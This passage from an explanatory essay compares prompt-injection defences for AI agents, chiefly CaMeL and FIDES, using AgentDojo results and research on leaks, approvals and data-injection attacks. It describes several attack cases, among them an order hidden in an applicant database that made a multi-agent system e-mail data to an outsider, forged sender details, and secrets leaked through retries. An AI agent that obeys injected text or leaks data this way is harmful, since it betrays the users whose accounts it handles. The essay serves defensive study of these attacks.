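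Both papers present rivals to CaMeL, so their developers had more reason to tune their own systems than to tune CaMeL. There is also evidence that the language model caused many of CaMeL's failures. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, resisted the attack but failed the task. In 84% of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. The model had written valid but incomplete programs in these runs, which the security checks had not blocked.

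A company whose model writes better code should therefore have fewer tasks fail, but it would still pay more per task. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

Security policies reduce the number of completed tasks further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed. *SPA* (2026) measured a similar effect in another system that plans first and tracks data. The checks lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Four attacks succeeded without the checks, and none of 949 succeeded with them. In most blocked runs, the agent had tried to pass untrusted data as an argument to a sensitive tool, as happens with Bob's address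 in the honest run.

The main argument for CaMeL is that rewording an attack cannot add a line to the program. AgentDojo does not measure this benefit because its attacks are fixed. Recent models also resist most of those attacks without help, so CaMeL stopped only four more while reducing utility by 24 percentage points. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), an undefended agent running GPT-5.2 followed injected instructions in only 0.2% of cases. An attacker who adapts to the model would probably succeed more often, as Nasr and colleagues showed with other defences.

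### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL fixes the whole program before any untrusted text arrives, whereas FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has finished. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data.

The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read the meeting notes, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both:

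{Ann, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}

FIDES checks these labels before a tool call. One policy permits a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. Another permits sending a message only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. A developer can also set different rules for different arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient while allowing the message text to come from the web.

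When a tool returns an untrusted e-mail, FIDES hides its contents from the planner behind a variable name, much like the Dual LLM design. The planner can open the variable if it needs to, but FIDES then treats everything the planner decides as untrusted, so the policy may block later actions.

The planner can avoid this by asking a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose the customer wants the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an e-mail requests one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, which gives the e-mail's author only one bit of influence over the planner. A second query puts the date and time into a variable that the calendar tool uses but the planner doesn't see. A hostile e-mail could create a false appointment, but it could not make the planner send the mailbox to a stranger. Red Hat describes a related design, Type-Directed Privilege Separation,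 in which models without privileges convert all risky text into approved types of data and pass on no free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
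| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The number of successful attacks comes from the researchers' own review, which excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open a variable and follow instructions it contained. Using a more capable model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss of utility, raising the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

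The zero may not hold outside the benchmark, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to label its own data, and FIDES would not protect it from hostile text in a field that the company had wrongly marked as trusted.

### What the guarantees cover

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's planned branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. The guarantee assumes that the customer's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If a customer pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text gets the customer's authority.

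CaMeL's control over data has less formal support. Garby and colleagues point out that there is no proof that CaMeL's interpreter tracks every flow, and they found two ways secrets can leak. In the first, a program changes a variable only if a secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though the unchanged value now reveals that the balance is high. In the second, CaMeL retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

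An outsider couldn't easily exploit either weakness in the mail assistant, because the planner that writes the program never sees the outsider's text, but a program could still leak this way by accident. Garby and colleagues' language for agents has a machine-checked proof that public results do not depend on secrets, except for what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

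FIDES guarantees a weaker property, called explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from copying confidential data to a place where an unauthorised person can read it, but not from revealing confidential information through its choice of actions. If the agent books a slot in a lawyer's public calendar only when a confidential e-mail mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the booking learns about the lawsuit, even though the agent copied no text from the e-mail. The guarantee also does not cover timing or the size of network messages, so an attack like Whisper Leak would still work.

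*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a security standard that allows for intended disclosure. The standard compares an agent with a hypothetical one that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the hypothetical one would not.

Suppose a customer has told the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who e-mails the assistant an order to send the calendar gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the attacker also obtains a password-reset code, the assistant fails the test, because no genuine request would have revealed the code.

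Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers the content and order of messages, and assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. If the agent reads a hostile e-mail and then a secret while it still has the sending tool, the model can send the secret before the software withdraws the tool.

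This restriction would prevent the mail assistant from replying, since it has to send something after reading an e-mail. Dongol notes that an agent with all its calls blocked would also pass his test, so a developer has to measure utility separately.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The customer can word the request for Bob's document so that the planner can write every step in advance. But if the request is "Do whatever Bob asks in his e-mail", the planner can't choose its tools until it has read the e-mail. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as depending on data in this way, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design.

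A planner can prepare for several possibilities by adding branches to its program. This is difficult when an agent operates a computer through its screen, where a button may have moved or an unexpected window may open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to such agents. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 3.7 branches, while the most elaborate kind of plan for computer use averaged 39.7, because nearly every expected screen needed its own fallback. More branches also give an attacker more options, since false information on the screen can steer the agent into a branch meant for another situation.

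Dividing work among several agents can also let untrusted text reach a planner as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to query a database of job applicants and another to send the results to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary of the applicants, which included an order that the researchers had hidden in the database, into its written instructions to the sending agent. The sending agent's planner treated the whole text as a request from its user and added a step that e-mailed the data to an outsider.

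To address this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that data from the database is still treated as untrusted wherever it goes. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL independently and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

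### Policies and approvals

CaMeL and FIDES enforce policies that somebody has to write. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain these policies. Willison says this makes him "deeply nervous" because, even after two decades of work on application security, he finds such rules hard to get right. The company could write the policies for its customers, but it would not know which of a customer's contacts may see which documents.

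When a policy cannot settle a case, the system asks the user for approval. People who receive many such requests tend to approve them without reading them, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list as a safety risk in itself.

User approval is also safer when it covers a specific message and recipient. In one of Dongol's examples, the customer approves a reply, and the software then allows the next message, whatever it contains. A hostile e-mail can make the agent use that permission to send private data, and the software then blocks the real reply. If the customer approves the exact text and recipient, the software allows an injected message only if it is identical to the approved one. An attacker who can time the agent's steps may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, but this leaks far less.

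Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that systems such as FIDES should reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Earlier tests counted a task as failed if a policy blocked one of its steps, and compared the defended agent with an undefended one that could act freely. In practice, many products ask for approval before every consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action doesn't comply with the policy.

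Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner about the policies so it can avoid violating them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the list is genuine instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed as few as about half the approvals that FIDES did. But vouching for an e-mail gives all of its contents the user's authority, so overlooking one hostile line among the ten would do more damage than approving one bad action.

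### False content that breaks no rule

In the run with hostile notes, the policy blocked the document because the stranger was not a permitted reader. If the attacker had instead changed the document's name, and Bob was allowed to read both versions, the assistant would have sent Bob last year's price list and every check would have passed. Similarly, an e-mail could make the quarantined model write a misleading summary. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring trusted arguments, but no summary of a stranger's e-mail could meet that requirement.

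*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested a more deceptive attack, in which untrusted text gives the agent false information rather than orders by imitating data it trusts, such as the name of an e-mail's sender. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL in its normal mode, and up to 50.0% of the time against other defences. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of them, using policies the researchers had extended to cover the agent's final answer. Complete policies are much harder to write for a real system than for a benchmark, according to the paper.

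Strict tracking works here because the software keeps the real sender's name separate from the text of the e-mail. Tracking can't protect against false information in the text, such as the fraudster's account number, which even a perfect filter would let through.

### Use in products

The measures reported for widely used products are simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. In August 2026, Red Hat described filters as the most common protection against prompt injection. Kolluri and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot ask for human confirmation before consequential actions. In the programming tool Visual Studio Code, Copilot's chat function can read data without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software controls for meeting its Rule of Two, but it is studying whether other AI agents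 could supervise instead.

Some agents can run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs they can reach. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that the agent OpenClaw offers this as an option, and that OpenClaw's documentation describes it as "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox would protect the rest of a customer's computer from the mail assistant, but it would not stop the assistant from sending a confidential contract to a stranger, because the assistant has to be able to send mail.

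According to Red Hat, one reason stronger designs spread slowly is that developers have to build privilege separation into each application, so a platform can't add it for everyone. The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from research prototypes working on simulated accounts, so it is unclear how often real customers would have requests blocked.

The mail assistant is a better candidate than most agents because it does only a few kinds of work. The company could let it reply automatically to people already in a conversation, attach only documents that the recipient may read, and ask the customer about everything else. Applying these rules doesn't require judging whether an e-mail is hostile, and the customer would mostly be asked about new recipients, where a mistake would do the most harm.
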